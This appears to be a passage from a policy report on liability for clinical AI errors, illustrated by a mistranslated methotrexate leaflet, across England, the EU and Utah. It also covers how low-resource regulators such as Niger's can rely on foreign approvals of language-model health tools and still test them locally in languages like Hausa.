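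Suing the maker directly would be harder. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it defines products as goods and electricity, and it is doubtful that this covers software running on a distant server. Medical Protection has published a call for Parliament to define AI systems as products. It defends doctors against claims, so it would gain if makers paid more of them. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act. A better definition would not solve a problem raised by APIL, an association of injury lawyers, that patients may have to bring costly international claims against foreign developers.

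### What the National Commission would change

The British regulator set up its National AI Commission in September 2025. The minutes of the commission's second meeting describe uncertainty about liability as a significant blocker to adoption. According to Patient Safety Learning, respondents to the call for evidence strongly agreed that accountability should not rest with one person or institution.

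The final report, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), came out on 10 September with 44 recommendations. The first concerns how to decide whether an AI product is a medical device and in which class. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* explains that many makers now declare their own AI products to be in the lowest class, so regulators know little about the risks. The Commission also wants:

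- staged authorisation, in which a new tool starts in organisations that can show they are ready for it, with extra risk controls while evidence comes in;
- a way for the regulator to authorise planned changes in advance;
- regular reports on performance, including any decline;
- a better Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report harm;
- fines for manufacturers that break the rules.

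Manufacturers, health organisations and clinicians would each have duties. When a manufacturer sells to a health organisation, the contract should record the risk controls each side has promised, so that front-line staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". For the methotrexate leaflet, the contract might require the manufacturer to test Arabic dosing instructions and the trust to have an Arabic reader check them. Such a contract would probably prevent more injuries than any change to liability law. But the patient is not a party to it, so it mainly determines who bears the cost after the trust has paid her.

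The plan also might not cover this tool. HTN reports that under current British guidance, software that only transcribes or summarises consultations, or drafts letters for a clinician to review, is not a medical device. A company could describe leaflet translation similarly. The exclusion relies on the clinician's review, which gave no protection in this case.

The report offers little on compensation. It asks the health department to bring together organisations from across the UK to work on redress for patients whose care falls below a reasonable standard. Medical Protection welcomed the report's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for risks they cannot manage, but regretted that it made no specific recommendation on product liability law. Waiting for the Law Commission is defensible, but it leaves patients with the same two routes to compensation.

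On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the first deadlines: draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026, a consultation on classification in 2027 and a full timetable by spring 2027. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the regulator is immediately starting trials of monitoring after deployment. On redress, however, the government has committed to little more than a series of meetings.

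### Europe's new law on defective products

The EU has gone further in holding makers liable. Its revised Product Liability Directive, passed in 2024, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, and each member state must write it into national law. The directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet.

If the woman is in Berlin, she could therefore sue the company that sold the translation tool without showing that the company was careless. If the company is outside the EU, she could sue the tool's importer or the company's authorised representative. The company that supplied the underlying model may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. A hospital that builds its own tool may count as the manufacturer, because the Directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The Directive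 exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is responsible for that product.

The patient has to prove that the tool was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Few patients could show how a language model went wrong, so the Directive eases this burden. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the tool was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or the causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

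A company might reply that the leaflet is information, not a product. It could cite a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper column on herbal remedies. The column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The translation tool seems different, because the software's purpose is to produce correct text, whereas the newspaper only printed the columnist's words. But the new Directive's preamble keeps the distinction between information and products, so companies will probably make this argument.

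It is also unclear whether one wrong translation makes the tool defective. The legal test is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect, and no translator, human or machine, is perfect. A warning to "have all translations checked" would help the company only a little because, under the preamble, warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. The patient could cite a 2015 case on pacemakers, in which the Court of Justice held that if a group of devices has an abnormally high risk of failure, every device in the group can count as defective. If the tool gets far more doses wrong in Arabic than comparable tools do, she could argue that its Arabic function is defective as a whole. Separate test results for each language would then be valuable evidence, and a company that had never tested Arabic would have none to use in its defence.

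The rule on updates is important for products built on rented models. Under the old law, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The new Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a software update, or the lack of a safety update, within the manufacturer's control. Another company's updates count as within the manufacturer's control if it authorised or agreed to them. Suppose the tool translated "every week" correctly until the vendor replaced the model in March. A start-up whose contract allows such replacements could not avoid liability to the patient by blaming the vendor, though it could try to recover the money from the vendor afterwards.

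Under the Directive, the doctor's approval does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, because a manufacturer remains fully liable when someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. Whether the doctor or hospital is also liable depends on national law, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal for common rules on fault in AI cases. National laws differ enough that the National Ethics Councils (2026) of Portugal, Spain and Italy set out each country's liability model separately in a joint opinion on AI in health care. They also discuss the idea of a "liability sandbox" for testing liability arrangements before applying them generally.

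### Utah's prescribing pilots

A 2024 Utah law lets a state office sign agreements that temporarily relax state rules for companies testing AI products. One pilot under this law lets software from Doctronic renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Another, which began on 5 October 2026, lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician in the acne pilot approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

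These stages determine who could have stopped an error, but not directly who pays for it. The state's permission mainly deals with the rule that only licensed people may prescribe. A patient's private claim would normally still fall under ordinary Utah law. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, so it could not cause the methotrexate injury, but a hypothetical service with the same stages could if it prescribed the drug and wrote the Arabic instructions.

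| Patient | Physician's role | Who would probably answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60th | Approves the prescription first | The physician and the company |
| 300th | Reviews it afterwards | The company, and the physician if a prompt review would have prevented the harm |
| 3,000th | Checks a weekly sample | The company, unless the physician had seen the same error before and ignored it |

Even the 60th patient's physician may have a defence, because the physician could have seen only a correct on-screen prescription for methotrexate once a week while the Arabic instructions went straight to the patient's phone. The pilot's designers would need to specify whether "approving" covers everything the patient receives.

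As the physician becomes less involved, the company becomes the main defendant, and it is uncertain whether a Utah court would treat it as a health care provider or a manufacturer. If the court treats it as a provider, the patient must show that it fell below the standard of a careful provider, and the state's limit of US$450,000 on compensation for pain and suffering would normally apply. If the court treats it as a manufacturer, the patient must show that the software was an unreasonably dangerous product, and American courts disagree about whether software is a product at all. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance covering its AI, which partly answers the question of who can pay. Utah could reasonably require such insurance in every pilot and publish the terms so that patients know about it.

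The numbers in the stages look small for a general release. If the physician found no serious error in 500 decisions, the true rate of serious error could be as high as about 0.6%. If a tenth of those patients used Spanish, only 50 decisions would be in Spanish, and the upper limit for those would be 6%. It would be safer to start the count again for each language than to end close supervision in Spanish because of 450 successes in English.

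### The records she would need

| | England | EU, tool sold from 9 December 2026 | Utah, after close supervision ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First defendant | NHS trust | Tool's manufacturer, or the hospital under national law | The company |
| What she must prove | Substandard care caused the harm | A defect caused the harm | Negligence, or a dangerous defect |
| Main uncertainty | Whether software is a product, if she sues the maker | Whether one bad translation shows a defect | Whether the company is a provider or a manufacturer |
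| Usual time limit | Three years from learning of the injury and its cause | Three years from learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable | For malpractice, two years from discovery and at most four in all |

In all three places, she would need the doctor's original text and the exact Arabic text she received. She would also want the model version, its instructions and settings, the name of whoever approved the leaflet, and any earlier complaints about wrong doses. Running the tool again is a poor substitute for these records because it may translate correctly the second time, by chance or because the vendor has replaced the model, and the company could present this as evidence that the tool works.

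NHS Resolution advises organisations to record which tools and versions they used at a given time. Yang and Xu recommend an audit trail that also includes the clinician's changes to the model's text. The trail should record whether the approver could read the text, because otherwise approval by an Arabic-speaking pharmacist looks the same as approval by a doctor who can't read Arabic.

The EU's AI Act will require clinics to keep logs for at least six months, but the patient has three years to sue. A hospital that deletes its logs after seven months might comply with the Act and still destroy the evidence she needs. Hospitals should keep the logs for at least as long as patients can bring a claim.

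### Approving what one cannot read

The simplest rule, that the clinician always answers for an error, has advantages. The patient knows who treated her but may never learn which company's model translated a leaflet she was given. Doctors are licensed and usually insured, and the doctor chose to give her the leaflet. If doctors could blame the software, they might check its output less carefully.

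But liability can improve checking only if checking is possible. Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 translated leaflets a year and one in a thousand has a dangerous dosing error, putting ten patients a year at risk. Doctors who cannot read the translations would catch almost none of these errors, however heavy the penalty. A qualified translator who caught nine in ten would miss one. Clinicians in the Kenyan and Nigerian studies often accepted harmful advice even in a language they read well.

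Doctors also worry about liability for rejecting AI advice. Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys, quotes Medical Protection's warning that a clinician who rejects sound AI advice may face a negligence claim if things go wrong, while one who follows bad advice becomes the obvious target for a claim. This dilemma is real for a difficult diagnosis but much less so for a translation, because a patient is unlikely to sue a doctor for insisting on an interpreter unless the wait caused harm.

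The doctor could also have checked the translation. An interpreter on the telephone could have asked the woman when she would take her next tablet, and the answer "tomorrow" would have exposed the error. An independent program could have translated the Arabic back into English, which would probably have caught a change from "week" to "day" but would not have shown whether the Arabic was clear to her. Using the same model for both directions is less reliable because it may repeat its own mistake.

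It therefore seems fair to hold the doctor responsible for the original instructions, and for handing over an unread translation when a proper check was available. The hospital should answer if it provided no such check, and the maker should answer for the mistranslation. In the United States, the AMA has proposed a similar division, with physicians, developers and health organisations each accountable for their own part (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Its framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can determine who pays, regardless of legal fault (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA speaks for doctors, so it has an interest in spreading the cost, but the point about contracts applies to a small clinic in any country that rents a model from a much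 larger company.

A patient in intensive care should not have to work out these shares herself. She could claim the full amount from the hospital, which would then recover the maker's share, as can already happen in England if the trust's contract provides for it. New Zealand and the Nordic countries go further and compensate many treatment injuries without proof of negligence. Under such a scheme she might be paid within months, while a dispute about defective software could take years. But if a public fund pays for the mistakes, the maker has little reason to improve the model's Arabic. The fund would therefore need the power to reclaim its money from the maker, and the logs to prove its case.

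## Relying on another country's approval

Liability law deals with injuries after they happen. Preventing them requires examining a tool before patients use it, and many countries have few or no people who could examine a language model. The kind of assessment the FDA is considering would require clinicians, statisticians and software engineers, but a small regulator may have a handful of pharmacists who are also responsible for vaccines, syringes and counterfeit pills. WHO recommends that governments have an agency assess and approve models for health care, but only "as resources permit", according to the UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*.

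A regulator without the staff for a full review can use another regulator's work. This is called reliance, which IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) defines as giving "significant weight" to someone else's assessment when making one's own decision. The relying regulator remains accountable, so a ministry that follows Singapore's judgement is still responsible for its decision if that judgement is wrong.

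### How reliance works

Suppose a company already has approval for a malaria tablet from a well-staffed regulator and wants to sell it in another country. Under a procedure that WHO (2018) set up for medicines, the company decides whether the second regulator may see the first regulator's confidential assessment. The second regulator then checks that the tablet and the factory are the same, looks at local matters such as labelling and storage in the heat, and makes its own decision. A similar procedure for diagnostic tests has 41 participating authorities. WHO reports that this procedure has led to 38 registrations, which took 71 days on average.

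For devices, IMDRF describes three types of reliance. In work-sharing, regulators divide a task. For example, one audit of a manufacturer's quality system can serve several countries. In an abridged review, which Singapore and Brazil both offer, the regulator starts from a foreign assessment and examines only what needs local attention. In recognition, the regulator accepts the foreign decision with little or no review, as Britain does with some Australian certificates.

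The steps are much the same for each type:

1. Check that national law allows reliance. It often does if nothing forbids it.
2. Choose a regulator to rely on, and work out how its risk classes correspond to one's own.
3. Get the evidence, preferably from public records or the manufacturer, because agreements between regulators can take a long time.
4. Confirm that the product is the same one.
5. Review whatever differs locally, and decide.
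6. Keep track of later changes, recalls and withdrawals.

The second step can go wrong if the foreign regulator never reviewed the product. IMDRF gives the example of a regulator that leaves low-risk devices out of its programme because its partner does not assess them. Language models will often go unreviewed too. American law exempts some software that advises professionals, and China may not treat a chatbot that works only from a patient's words as a device. A company could truthfully say that its tool is legally on sale in both countries even though neither regulator has reviewed it.

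The fourth step is harder for a language model than for a tablet, which can stay the same for years. Brazil's regulator asks whether a device is "essentially identical" to the approved one, including its components, intended use and study results. A tool built on a rented model can fail that test as soon as the vendor replaces the model.

In July 2026 WHO published its first list of device regulators whose work others may rely on. It has 12 entries, including the United States, China, Brazil, Russia and a European network that counts as one. The list includes no African regulators and does not include India's. WHO (2026) based the list on IMDRF's management committee and on the regulators already recognised by WHO's own product-testing programme, and it will evaluate the listed regulators' performance later. A place on the list is therefore weak evidence that a regulator can assess language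 models.

### What exists for AI

Reliance works better when regulators ask for similar evidence. Efforts to align these requirements for AI include WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), the network described in HealthAI's *What is the GRN?*, and cooperation between African regulators.

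| | Who takes part | What it binds them to | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO guidance | Addressed to all member states | Nothing | Principles and recommendations; effect on national rules hard to measure |
| IMDRF | Device regulators from around the world | Nothing; each decides what to apply | Ten principles, a reliance playbook and a draft on managing AI devices |
| HealthAI network | Ten countries | A membership agreement, with terms on sharing data | Ten agreements; no published count of warnings sent |
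| African Medicines Agency | African Union states that have ratified its treaty | Cooperation; national regulators still decide | No known review of a medical language model |

WHO's guidance, issued in January 2024, covers large multimodal models, which can take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images. AI CERTs, a training company, refers to a version from March 2025. The guidance warns that health systems could come to depend on models that companies update only for rich countries. AuntMinnie's *WHO*, a news report on the guidance, gives another of its examples, in which a health ministry in a poor country asks a model to summarise how to treat a disease and gets an approach that only a rich country could follow.

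IMDRF's ten principles for manufacturers include testing clinicians and software together and using data that represent the intended patients. The patient characteristics given as examples include age, sex, ethnicity and location, but not language. In its 2026 draft, IMDRF says it may sometimes be appropriate to apply a clinical evaluation from one country to another if the patients, the disease and medical practice are similar and someone has documented this. Those criteria are sensible for a scanner, but for a language model they should also include the language of the questions and answers.

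HealthAI, a non-profit agency, helps governments assess and improve their regulation of AI in health. Britain was the first to join its network, in June 2025, and Portugal became the tenth member in July 2026. Members can list locally validated tools in a shared directory and are meant to warn one another of harm. HealthAI's description of the network includes no commitment by members to accept one another's approvals.

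The warnings could be the most useful part for a small regulator, if they reach the office that can act on them. Britain and Portugal joined through their device regulators, but India's partners are a research institute and the government's AI programme, and Brazil's is the health ministry, so someone in those two countries has to pass the warnings on. Countries outside the network cannot count on getting them. WHO (2026) is working towards a global database of field safety notices, which tell users about a faulty device. One obstacle is that many regulators publish these notices as PDFs, which are hard for software to sort.

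African regulators have more experience of sharing work on medicines than on AI. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia have assessed some medicines together since 2013, though each country makes its own decision. Other southern African countries later joined the scheme. The African Medicines Agency's remit includes medical devices, but neither the agency nor the regional schemes appear to have organised a joint assessment of a language model. In September 2025, WHO held a workshop for African regulators on monitoring devices after sale. That month Zambia became the first African member of HealthAI's network, and iAfrica reported that Zambia would work with Britain, Singapore and India on oversight tools.

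### A file from Singapore arrives in Niger

Suppose Singapore has approved the start-up's fever tool for nurses who work in English. Niger's health ministry wants community health workers to use it in Hausa, and the start-up sends the ministry its file.

The ministry cannot simply recognise the approval, because the users and the language have changed, but it does not have to repeat the whole review.

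| In the file | Does it carry over? | What Niger still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the start-up's quality system | Yes, if current | Nothing more |
| Software tests | Yes, for the same version | A check on the phones that health workers carry |
| Security tests | Mostly | A check of local connections and of what happens if a phone is stolen |
| Known failures and complaints | Yes | A test of whether each failure also occurs in Hausa |
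| Accuracy in English | No | Results in Hausa |
| Study of feverish children in Singapore | Only in part | Cases that reflect malaria, meningitis and malnutrition in Niger |
| Treatment advice | No | A check against Niger's guidelines and available drugs |
| Study with nurses | No | A trial with community health workers |
| Where to send a sick child | No | Local clinics, distances and opening hours |

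A tool's failures in one country are more likely to recur in another than its successes. If the tool missed drowsy babies in Singapore, the ministry should assume that it will miss them in Niger until someone shows otherwise. Even a tool that caught every case in Singapore may fail when a mother describes the drowsiness in Hausa. The complaints file may therefore be more useful to the ministry than the accuracy figures, and the ministry should insist on seeing it even if the start-up calls it confidential.

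Disease patterns matter because the same symptoms can point to different illnesses in different countries. Singapore has dengue and almost no local malaria. In Niger, malaria peaks around the rainy season, and meningitis epidemics tend to come in the dry months. A tool trained to suggest dengue first could dangerously delay treatment for a child with meningitis. Health records also carry hidden assumptions because, as IMDRF notes, they reflect what patients could afford and what they preferred, as well as what was medically best.

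The ministry should also ask who examined the evidence. Singapore's abridged route relies on other regulators' reviews, so a Singaporean approval that Niger accepts could rest on an American one. The American decision may in turn rest on a comparison with an older product. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, warn that small differences can build up over a series of such comparisons, and that the FDA could clear a language model by comparing it with software that contains no language model. IMDRF suggests that a regulator decide in advance whether to accept only approvals that followed a full review, which seems wise for language models.

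The local tests need not be expensive. Clinicians who speak Hausa could write 300 emergency cases and 300 mild ones. If the tool missed none of the emergencies, that would be enough to rule out a miss rate above 1%, and the mild cases would show whether it sends everyone to hospital. At US$9.17 per assessment, the rate paid in the Rwandan study, having two clinicians mark all 600 answers would cost about US$11,000, plus the cost of writing the cases. The ministry could then run the tool in a few clinics with close supervision before releasing it more widely. IMDRF also recommends a phased release.

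A foreign approval becomes less useful the more a tool has to be adapted. If the tool does poorly in Hausa, the start-up could retrain the model on Hausa conversations, but Singapore would not have assessed the retrained model, and the start-up would have to produce some of the evidence in the upper half of the table again. IMDRF calls this kind of retraining localisation and distinguishes it from customisation, in which the manufacturer chooses among settings it has already validated. More of the foreign approval still applies after customisation. Giving the tool Niger's malaria guideline to search would change it less than retraining would, but the start-up would still have to test the result.

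### Lower costs and earlier access

If every country demanded a full review, the start-up would probably never apply in Niger. With common standards, the company can prepare one core file, and a small regulator can spend its time on questions that nobody else can answer. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) recommends this division of labour and gives monitoring products after sale as an example of work that should stay national. Rogério Gaspar, who directs WHO's regulation department, made a similar case for the list of device regulators, saying that building on each other's work makes "better use of limited resources" (Eglovitch, 2026, *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*).

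Repeating Singapore's encryption tests in Niger would benefit nobody. The argument for relying on another country's approval is weaker for clinical evidence, because the 71-day average decision time comes from diagnostic tests. A malaria test strip does not have to interpret what a patient says, so its laboratory results predict its performance in another country much better than a language model's would. A ministry that promised an equally quick decision on a language model might be tempted to skip the Hausa tests to meet the deadline.

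### Rules written elsewhere

Critics of common standards can point out that richer states usually write them. *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) reports that IMDRF's ten principles are practically identical to those the United States, Britain and Canada published in 2021. WHO drew more widely for its guidance. Its 21-member expert group included three people at universities in Uganda and South Africa.

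Advice to keep training data separate from test data is no worse for having been written first by three rich countries, but regulators from those countries may overlook things that matter elsewhere. Regulators who work mainly in English have less reason to include language in a list of patient characteristics. Officials from Niger or Nigeria would probably have suggested it.

Dependence on foreign companies is a more serious objection. Approval permits a company to sell a tool but does not normally oblige it to keep the Hausa version working. If Niger's health workers come to rely on the tool and the start-up drops Hausa to save money, the ministry has no quick replacement. In its draft, IMDRF asks manufacturers to announce the end of support with clear timelines and to suggest alternatives. This is only advice, so the ministry should make both steps a condition of the purchase contract and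 also require notice of every change of model.

IMDRF's playbook says that no outside body should impose reliance on a regulator, and that a regulator should be free to end its reliance programme. This freedom may be hard to use if a donor is paying for the tool or if no one at the ministry can tell when the tool is getting worse. A ministry also gains no control by rejecting foreign reviews if it has no reviewers of its own. The most useful national powers are probably those to refuse a tool that fails in the local language and to stop its use quickly.

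### Sharing the tests but not the decision

Ong and colleagues want common standards that leave room for local rules. They also call for more regulatory science, meaning research into how to assess health products. They cite a review that found researchers had recommended reporting 220 different items about AI models and their data. Without an agreed selection of these items, Niger could receive two files on similar tools and be unable to compare them.

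They also propose global "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under supervision and with lighter rules, while researchers study how one country's policies work alongside another's. A sandbox could show whether evidence from Singapore predicts results in Niger, which nobody knows yet. But running one takes skilled staff, whom a ministry that cannot review a file is unlikely to have, so a regional sandbox would be more realistic.

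To reduce dependence on foreign companies, Ong and colleagues want international help for health systems to run models on their own equipment, as a fallback if a commercial service fails. This would protect Niger against a lost connection or a cancelled contract. The fallback would need its own Hausa tests, though, since small local models have done very badly in that language. Ong and colleagues also insist that researchers from poorer countries take part in all this work, although they themselves are all affiliated with institutions in Singapore, the United States, Germany and Britain.

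Countries that share a language could also share the cost of testing in it. Niger and Nigeria both need to know whether a tool works in Hausa, as Kenya and Tanzania do for Swahili. One regional team could write the test cases and rerun them for each new version. Each country would add its own guidelines, drugs and referral routes, and a short check for local usage, since Hausa speakers borrow more French words in Niger and more English ones in Nigeria. Each ministry could then approve a named version of the tool for named users and languages. The approval would lapse if the model changed and no one repeated the tests.
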